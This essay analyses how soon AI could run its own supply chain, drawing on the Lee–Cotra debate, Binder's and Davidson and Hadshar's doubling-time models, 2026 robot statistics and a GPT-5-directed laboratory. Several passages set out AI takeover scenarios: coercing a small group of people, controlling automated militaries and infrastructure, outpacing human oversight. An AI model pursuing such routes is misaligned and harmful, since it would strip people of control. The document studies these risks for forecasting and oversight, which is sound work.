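Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts similarly says that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

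If an AI took as long as Lee's stranded humans, its chips would wear out before it could replace them. Cotra gives two reasons it might be faster. Companies would already have trained AIs to do this work because automating it was profitable, or AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

They also disagreed about how profitable automating fabs would be. Lee suspected that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those people might not make a fab much faster. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips was already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and that automation would help companies build more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

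Lee's thought experiment is strong evidence that an AI would struggle if it lost its human experts overnight. It is weaker evidence about gradual automation, in which engineers would be present for years to correct the machines. But commercial training would cover only the jobs that someone paid to automate. Collier asked about the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain, where there is less incentive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn those jobs along with everything else, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history at about the same time. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can learn a wide range of jobs.

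#### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population. They would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and the people would fill the gaps. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society through people with earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions.

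His reason is that the work is spread around the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there fails. Even if robots do 99 per cent of each job, people have to be in all those places to do the rest. He added that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could instead use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

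For takeover, how many people an AI still needs may matter more than when it becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Such a group would be easier to guard or pay than millions of workers, and the rest of humanity could no longer stop the AI by refusing to work.

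In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines further milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people were removed:

- **Adequacy:** machines can barely keep producing on their own, where previously output would have fallen to zero.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise without the people.

Cotra applies these both to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power plants. Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but an industry could make a few chips without people and still decay faster than it could repair itself. Supremacy in production is well beyond bare self-sufficiency. Cotra argues that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

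#### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee would bring his forecast forward if the number of robots grew rapidly, even if they were not especially capable, or if cost and repairability improved faster than he expects. Cotra wants measurements of how quickly robot hands are improving, and wants to know whether engineers are unable to build a very good hand or whether building one is merely unprofitable. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot route, but not necessarily for the nanotechnology route.

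Lee and Cotra interpret specialised automation differently. Lee expects companies to keep finding it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and pay a person to bring it parts. If robotics advanced quickly while few companies made humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any machine that took over more of the work as progress towards automation, whatever its shape, and would lengthen her timeline if this didn't happen. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production, from power generation to TSMC's fabs, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

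## How fast automated factories could multiply

If machines did all the mining, manufacturing and construction, factories could make the machines that run them, and a shortage of people would no longer limit how many factories an economy could run. The speed of an industrial explosion would then depend on its doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines or factories takes to produce an equal amount of new capacity. Most estimates put the first doublings at roughly one to two years. Some writers expect later doublings to take only weeks or days, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

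### Closure

A single robot very probably can't copy itself. A robot arm might bolt together a second arm from finished motors, gears and circuit boards, but it can't smelt copper or etch a chip. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots with only about 100 people supervising, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981). Even a plant like that has low closure if it buys its steel and electronics from other companies.

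How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what its surroundings supply. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It can "reproduce" very easily because someone else has done nearly all the manufacturing. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a much harder standard, nearly 100 per cent closure in matter, energy and information. A factory that met it would make all its own components and every tool needed to make them.

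High closure may not be enough to sustain exponential growth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95 per cent of its own mass. Each copy needs 5 tonnes of parts from outside, so ten doublings, which add 1,023 factories, need about 5,100 tonnes. Suppliers have to double their output each time the number of factories doubles, or the exponential growth stops. The missing 5 per cent is also likely to include the hardest parts to make, such as chips.

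The best-known early design for a closed factory came from a 1980 NASA summer study, whose proceedings Freitas and Gilbreath edited. The team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where it would grow using only local materials. In Freitas and Zachary's description, five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig up more soil around the edge. One section of the factory would extract useful elements, another would turn them into parts and electronics, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. The factory would expand outwards until it reached a planned size, and it could also make new seeds to send elsewhere.

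Freitas and Merkle explain that the team assumed a 100-ton seed partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much, about the mass of four Apollo lunar modules. The figure is not an estimate of the smallest factory that could copy itself. The team also considered having people on Earth supply instructions or operate the machines remotely, in which case the factory would not have had closure in information. Proving that the seed could make all its own parts would have required listing every screw, washer and spring in it, so the team instead argued that closure was plausible and proposed a method for finding and filling the gaps.

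On Earth, the industrial economy as a whole already makes all its own factories and machines. The main input it can't manufacture is human labour. Recent estimates therefore start from the whole economy and project how fast it could grow if machines replaced the workers.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

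"The Industrial Explosion" predicts that an industrial explosion will start after AI has begun to speed up its own development. It would also be slower than that speedup, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and robots take time to build. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies almost at once, but a company that designs a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions.

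In the first stage, people do physical work under AI direction, like the workers with cameras and earpieces in Cotra's example. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from making average workers more like the best ones, three from running firms better, and two from moving office workers into manual jobs. These multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

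A tenfold increase seems optimistic to me as a forecast for the whole economy, because the supply of machines and materials would have to keep up. A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks, so the brickworks has to expand too. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by saying that AI would have a smaller and slower effect on the quality of a firm's equipment than on its management.

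In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can collectively build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doublings would take.

The first method compares the value that manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its plant and equipment. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory in a year. The note gives US manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but these should almost certainly be trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, uses data from the same government agency and puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing must own far more of that than $5.4 billion, which is only one five-thousandth of the total.

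The error doesn't affect the ratio, which is about 2.1 years. (A summary table in the note also inverts the ratio, but the worked examples use it correctly.) If new machines went to work as soon as they were ready, capacity would compound at about 0.48 a year and double in about 17 months, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of replacing human labour, and that AI management would speed things up further. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

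Davidson and Hadshar's second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as an average worker, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because today's robot prices include the cost of human thinking that AI would do instead.

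According to another passage in the same appendix, the first doublings would probably take "a few years". History is more consistent with this longer figure. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

### How doubling times might fall to days

In the third stage, very small machines would build a wide range of products, if such machines are possible. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast these machines might multiply. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more conservative comparison, can double in about six weeks. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots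 could double.

These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly. They are weaker evidence about factories, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms made. In terms of closure, these animals are closer to von Neumann's machine on its lake of spare parts than to a factory that mines its own ore. Some algae grow from little more than sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals, and double within hours, but they can't build anything except more algae.

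Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry produces more. They think evidence from other industries suggests that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the cost of a robot halved. They assume that halving the cost would also halve the doubling time.

The available energy limits how many times the robot population could double. By their count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each robot needed only as much power as a human body, 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many. In their conservative calculation, the doubling time starts at one year and falls to a few days by the time robots reach that limit. It falls to a few hours in the median calculation and to less than a second in the aggressive one.

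A factory that doubles in less than a second is not credible, and this is a reason to doubt the other two answers, which come from the same formula. Davidson and Hadshar add that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. The estimate of about a year is based on existing machines, while the estimate of days assumes that costs would keep falling through about 30 doublings.

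### Binder's growth model

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the early doubling time in more detail. Binder is a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He uses US government input-output tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as how much electricity, ore and machining went into aluminium. Other tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

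The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Binder, however, applies the method to a much larger change than Leontief did.

Besides his self-copying automata, von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The equation is:

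(I − A)x = gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so the left side is whatever remains after production has used up its inputs. B holds the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The right side is therefore the new capital that every industry needs in order to grow at rate g. (Binder's posts keep wear in a separate table, but adding it to A gives the same equation.)

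An economy with one industry shows how this works. Suppose each unit of output uses up 0.4 units of inputs and wear, and producing one unit a year takes 0.9 units of capital. Then a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, and the equation becomes:

1 − 0.4 = 0.9g

So g is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67 a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 0.693 / 0.667, which is about 1.04 years. The doubling time would rise to 2.08 years if the industry needed twice as much capital, or if inputs and wear rose from 0.4 to 0.7, leaving half as much output to invest.

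With many industries, g is the fastest rate at which they can all grow together, and x is the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's model, construction rises from about 5 per cent of output to nearly 20 per cent, and machinery from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. He measures physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change enormously if machines made everything.

### Robot costs and the yearly doubling

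Binder says a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This is correct, since the robot would save $30,000 in 1,000 hours, or just under 42 days.

But the figure covers only the robot's body and leaves out electricity, downtime and the repairs that worry Lee. (His growth model adds the cost of computing separately.) A robot that worked 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks to pay for itself. One that cost $300,000 would need about 60 weeks even if it ran nonstop. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although Binder notes that one company already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500.

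Payback time also differs from doubling time. The owner of a profitable robot can afford another one, but a factory still has to make it, using steel and electricity from other factories. Binder's full model accounts for this, and robot prices matter less in it than one might expect. With factories running around the clock, a tenfold increase in the price of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

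The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another. The middle column allows for realistic downtime for maintenance and tool changes.

| Assumption added | Current operation | Around the clock, with downtime | Every hour, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
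| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's headline figure of a doubling roughly every year therefore assumes that people reinvest nearly everything. He thinks competition between companies and countries would push them toward this. He also considers his figures conservative, because they assume no new technology beyond what it takes to replace workers. For example, a factory designed for robots wouldn't need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs.

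### Construction delays, chips and the build-out

While a factory is being built, the steel and machines committed to it can't be used to make more steel and machines. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder counts about half the construction time as delay, because the materials arrive gradually. Even with an effective delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his model still gives a doubling time of about 18 months. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets a separate delay for each sector and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about a year.

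Chips are a more serious problem for the model. A commenter on the first post argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking accounts for only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. But he said he hadn't investigated the question in detail, and that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in the model.

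An industry's share of capital shows how much it would cost to double the industry, but may have little to do with how long doubling would take. For example, the makers of chipmaking equipment might not be able to expand every year even with more money, partly because of the tacit knowledge involved. If the supply of chips doubled only every three years, the rest of the economy could grow faster for a while by using fewer or simpler chips, but probably not indefinitely.

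The growth rate also applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine-tool makers. Using a simpler model of 71 sectors, Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double once AI could do human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

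The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes how investors could start this process. They divert a fixed share of GDP each year into an automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If s is the yearly investment and the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is:

K = (s / g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose s is 1 per cent of GDP, GDP stays constant and g is 0.67. The sector's capital would be worth about 1.4 per cent of GDP after one year, 10 per cent after three and 40 per cent after five. Most of the growth in the first year comes from the investors, but by the fifth year nearly all of the growth comes from the sector itself.

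### Energy and raw materials

Metals seem unlikely to slow the early doublings much. Copper is one of the harder cases, because miners have already used up many of the richest deposits. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that supplying an economy five times as large would require about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this barely changes his estimate of the growth rate, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

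Energy matters more. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At projected 2030 costs, an economy that ran on solar panels and batteries would double in about 18 months. A nuclear-powered economy would double in about 17 months. These figures don't include construction delays, and the solar estimate allows for only four hours of battery storage. When a commenter said this wasn't nearly enough, Binder agreed.

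The energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast an economy can grow on solar power. A present-day panel takes very roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. Even if all that energy went into making more panels, their number would take about eight months to double. Thinner panels that don't last as long could generate the energy used to make them sooner. Doubling in weeks would therefore require energy equipment very different from today's.

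### Tasks that resist automation

Binder argues that if machines could do 19 out of every 20 tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the people who used to do those 19 could all move to the last one. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

This argument works best if the remaining task is easy to learn and people can do it anywhere. With yearly doublings, production would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. If the remaining task took five years of training, workers would run short before the first trainees had finished. Lee's example of a broken machine at a remote mine in Chile is also a problem for the argument, because there could be enough workers in the world but none at the mine.

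Economists often expect hard-to-automate tasks to matter much more than Binder does. In a very preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that a growth explosion would be restrained by "weak links", which are slowly improving tasks that other production depends on. In their account of past US growth, the productivity of machines has grown much faster than that of workers, so tasks that people still do tend to fall behind.

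Binder replies that economists who forecast slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would keep doing a few essential tasks for years or for decades, and input-output tables from 2017 can't show which.

### Regulation, and whether any of this is likely

Governments could forbid fully automated factories or limit how many of them companies can build. Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and some country would eventually allow it. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Hadshar's note, describes Binder's result as doubling roughly every year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".

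Input-output data give only limited support for that description. The 2017 figures reflect the cost of the rules that US factories followed at the time, but they don't show how growth would respond to a ban on fully automated factories or to a long wait for each building permit. Binder's view that bans would fail is a political prediction. It is weaker if closure is low, since a country that wanted to automate might still need chips or robots from countries that refused to sell them.

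An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. I think this is right, because Binder's calculation assumes that AI can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He does argue that such an AI could also operate robots, and points out that remotely controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. But this example shows only that well-controlled machines can do some skilled physical work, not that they could do every job in a supply chain cheaply.

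His result still greatly weakens the common objection that, even with full automation, the time it takes to make steel, machines and buildings would by itself keep growth down to a few per cent a year.

### How much time people would have

If an automated industry doubled in size every year, it would take about six years and eight months to grow from 1 per cent of a dangerous size to the full size. During a six-month government inquiry, it would grow by about 40 per cent. If it doubled every week, it would reach the dangerous size in less than seven weeks, long before the inquiry finished.

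*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that speeding up technological change in general doesn't speed up the people who have to respond to it. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also mentions a US rule that requires the drug regulator to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Factories that doubled every week would more than quadruple in that time.

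If doubling times fell as the industry grew, most of the time to respond would come at the beginning. Suppose the first doublings take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued without limit, all the doublings together would take six years. Half of that time would pass while the industry grew to eight times its original size, when it might still seem too small to worry about. Physical limits would end the pattern at some point, but it would still be a mistake to wait for the fast doublings before responding.

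People would probably notice an industrial explosion early if they knew what to look for. Official input-output tables would be far too slow, because the survey behind them takes place every five years, and an industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time. Electricity demand, building permits and robot orders would show the growth much sooner. Binder expects the prices of machinery and construction work to rise first, as investors compete for them. He also thinks factories might employ more people during the boom, and most of those workers would see it as good news.

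Davidson and Hadshar note that, other things being equal, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. But the doubling time indicates how much warning people would get only if the AI started with a small share of industry. If companies had already put AI in charge of most of their factories, it would not need the factories to double again, and people might have very little time to respond even if growth was slow.

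## How much production is automated in 2026

Factories have more robots than ever, but people still keep the factories running, supply their materials and build most of what goes into them. AI systems have begun to choose and direct physical work, although the clearest examples come from laboratories that make tiny quantities of material.

### Industrial robots

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026 by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots during 2025, up 11 per cent, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China accounted for 59 per cent of 2025 installations, and Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent of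 the robots installed there.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian news report, gives more precise IFR figures of almost 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed. If the stock grew by 9 per cent to reach 5.08 million, it rose by about 420,000. The other new robots, about 180,000 or three in ten, offset old ones that had dropped out of the count.

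At 9 per cent a year, the number of robots would double in about eight years, whereas industry as a whole doubles in about one year in Binder's model. To double the number of robots during 2026, factories would have to install more than 5 million, about eight times as many as the IFR expects. These figures show that the growth Binder describes had not begun by 2025. They don't refute his projection, which starts only once AI can do the work people do.

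### Humanoid robots

The International Federation of Robotics counted humanoid robots for the first time in 2026. Companies sold about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The count covered robots that looked human-like and operated autonomously in settings designed for people, whether or not they had legs.

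Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said many of these robots were not doing productive work. Research institutions and companies had bought them to generate data for improving AI models. Car makers were running trials with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots. DCNews adds that Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's robot company, had not yet deployed its Atlas humanoid on a large scale and was still losing money.

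Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 97 per cent of the world total, according to an industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. According to the report, the industry had also moved past small trials into routine use.

The Chinese and IFR figures may not be comparable. The IFR excludes consumer and military humanoids, and shipment figures don't show whether robots went to production lines, research laboratories or stage shows. The claim of routine use comes from an industry body with an interest in making it, and it fits poorly with the small trials Bieller described.

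Even so, the Chinese figure is some evidence against Lee's caution, because rapid growth in humanoid numbers is one of the signs he is watching for. If factories made 80,000 humanoids in 2026, rather than the 10,000 in Cotra's illustration, annual doubling would bring output to 10 million a year three years sooner.

Bank of America estimates that companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, which implies that shipments double about every 13 months. That is close to the pace of Binder's model, but shipments of one product can grow this quickly from a small base because its makers can take workers, motors and chips from the rest of the economy. An economy that doubled every year would also have to double its supply of those inputs each year, and no forecast of humanoid sales shows that it could.

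### Plants without people, and robots that build

The number of robots in use is a poor measure of how many plants run without people. A car plant can have a thousand welding robots and still employ thousands of workers, while a bottling line with no robots may need very few people.

Manufacturers call a plant that runs unattended a "lights-out" or "dark" factory. The usual example is Fanuc, which announced its robot-building plant in 1980. Its later lines have reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days at a time, but technicians still prepare the line before each run and repair it afterwards. The total hours of human work behind each finished robot, including work by engineers, contractors and suppliers, would measure automation better than unattended running time.

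Robotic construction matters just as much for the projections, because construction makes up a much larger share of output in Binder's model than it does today. Companies sell machines that lay bricks, drill ceilings or drive piles for solar farms. Each machine does one job on a site where people do most of the others, so laying bricks faster may not finish a building sooner if the plumbing takes as long as before.

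### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

In a self-driving laboratory, software designs experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to design the next experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested this by having the AI model GPT-5 design experiments for a Ginkgo laboratory in Boston.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an attempt to make a fluorescent test protein more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture. Ginkgo's software turned these designs into instructions for robot arms, liquid dispensers and incubators. Each plastic plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. The laboratory then measured how much protein each mixture had made and sent the results back to GPT-5,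 which designed the next plates.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698.

GPT-5 had wide freedom within a narrow task. Before each run, a program checked that the plate had the right layout and control samples, and that it used available ingredients in volumes the machines could dispense. Because this check was meant to catch designs the laboratory couldn't carry out, it is weak evidence about whether software could catch a harmful order, which might be easy to carry out.

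People decided which ingredients to stock in the laboratory, which was devoted to making protein more cheaply. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the researchers asked it to rank them, then bought those that were available. It also proposed various enzymes, which are themselves proteins, but the team left most of them out because no supplier sold them.

The researchers also did a lot to improve the results. In the first round, copies of the same mixture sometimes differed by more than 40 per cent, so staff tested and adjusted the stock solutions by hand, which cut the typical variation to 17 per cent. After the third round, they changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data analysis tools and the paper that reported the earlier record. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, not from the robots' plates.

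Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting the AI alone for the gains. OpenAI also acknowledges that humans had to oversee reagents and improvements to the procedure, and that the work covered only one protein and one production system. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can direct a long series of physical tests, but it can't show how much of the saving GPT-5 would have achieved with less help.

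The laboratory was also far from being a factory. Each sample was 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water, and all the samples on 480 plates would have totalled about three litres. At about 0.8 grams of protein per litre, close to the best plate result among the leading mixtures the paper lists, six months of work would have produced little more than two grams of protein. The laboratory made none of its own robots, plates or dispensers.

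### The Genesis Mission

The US government wants AI to direct production as well as research. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), tells the department to provide tools for autonomous experiments and manufacturing, as far as is practicable and lawful. It also gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review robotic laboratories and production facilities that could do "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing", but this instruction did not include a commitment to build any.

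The order's security provisions mostly concern people and data. The department must follow federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and must vet outside users to "the highest standards". Collaborators must comply with export controls. The order doesn't limit what an AI may do with physical equipment or require a person to approve its actions, which leaves those limits to the department, its laboratories and other laws. Vetting can keep out hostile users, but it wouldn't stop a trusted scientist from giving an AI agent too much freedom.

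#### A working laboratory and a planned one

Ten days after the order, the Secretary of Energy commissioned the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), an automated laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) for studying microbes that live without oxygen. Ginkgo built it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* (2025). PNNL scientists believe it is the largest system of its kind in the world, but it occupies only 1,800 square feet, Tri-Cities Business News reports. Its 18 instruments need little intervention from operators, according to *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)*, a page from EMSL, the PNNL research centre that houses it.

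A flyer from EMSL (2025) describes AI agents guiding repeated cycles of experiments and improving the underlying models with each cycle. People choose the research questions. PNNL describes a laboratory-wide approach in which scientists confirm at checkpoints that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work continues. Their control depends on how frequent the checkpoints are, because a scientist who approves each experiment can catch a mistake much sooner than one who sees only a week's results.

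AMP2 produces data about microbes, not goods for sale, and it can't make its own instruments. It is a prototype for the larger Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), which Ginkgo will build under a $47 million contract. M2PC will have more than 100 connected instruments in 30,800 square feet, according to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*. Officials broke ground on 20 October 2026, and researchers should be able to use the facility in fiscal 2029.

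EMSL calls M2PC a flagship component of the Genesis Mission, but the department's Office of Science approved it in fiscal 2024, before the mission existed. AMP2 must also have been well under way by the time of the order. The government was already investing in autonomous laboratories, so these two projects are weak evidence of how quickly the mission can create new ones.

#### Software and robot testbeds

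The mission's software has advanced faster than its physical facilities. At a summit in July 2026, the department showed a platform that gives researchers one login for AI models, simulation tools and national laboratory datasets. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, as FedScoop reports in *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. By October, the mission had a first-year portfolio of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

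In the same month, the department announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds, led by the Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC laboratories. It describes them as using "Super Intelligence", which is its name for AI in general and doesn't mean that the systems are superintelligent. Only $2 million of the money comes from the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE taps 4 national labs for $30M robotics testbeds*. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office diverted other research funds to it, as Zhang notes.

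Two of the testbeds could produce evidence about the wider forecasts. Argonne will test whether robots improve with use and can transfer their skills to other instruments and laboratories. If they can't, that would count against Cotra's forecast, which depends heavily on robots that can learn many jobs. Brookhaven will catalogue how robots fail. It will check whether an experiment met its scientific requirements as well as whether the robot made the right movements, because a robot can pour a liquid perfectly and still ruin an experiment if the liquid is wrong.

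### The gap between these facilities and a self-copying industry

The Boston laboratory and AMP2 have very low closure. GPT-5 supplied many of the instructions for the Boston experiments, but people and outside companies supplied the materials, energy and machines. A more capable AI would improve either laboratory's experiments but would not enable the laboratory to make a spare robot arm.

The construction time of such facilities is another measure of the gap. M2PC will open about five years after its approval, long enough for five doublings at the pace of Binder's model. This comparison exaggerates the physical difficulty, because a public research building has to wait for budgets and contracts. Private companies can build much faster, as Tesla did in Shanghai, but an AI that relied on public institutions would face the same delays as M2PC.

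The AI systems also lack the authority to expand the facilities they direct. GPT-5 could choose a mixture, but people decided what to buy, when to change the equipment and whether to run another round. An AI trying to build its own industry would need control over purchasing, construction and repairs, or people willing to act on its requests. Andon Labs already lets AI agents order stock for its shops, so companies may hand over purchasing well before robots can do the repairs.

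The gap is narrowing fastest in programming. PNNL says that five years ago a software engineer might have needed months or years to set up a robot system to move laboratory equipment, and that language models can now program precise movements in minutes. Bob Runkle, who directs its robotics centre and isn't a programmer, says he can control an experiment in ordinary English. These are the laboratory's claims about its own system, and faster programming doesn't make a robot's hands stronger or its motors last longer. But if the claims hold up elsewhere, factories could use the robots they already own for many more tasks.

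## What a nanofactory would be and what laboratories can do so far

Car plants and robotic laboratories already do part of what a fully automated factory would do, but nobody has built even a crude nanofactory. The evidence that one could work comes from theory, from living cells and from experiments in which researchers place a few atoms at a time. In the most important of these experiments, from 2025 and 2026, researchers at a Canadian company built tiny carbon structures by pressing molecules against a surface at chosen points, in a vacuum and at temperatures close to absolute zero. Their largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms.

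### Building by position

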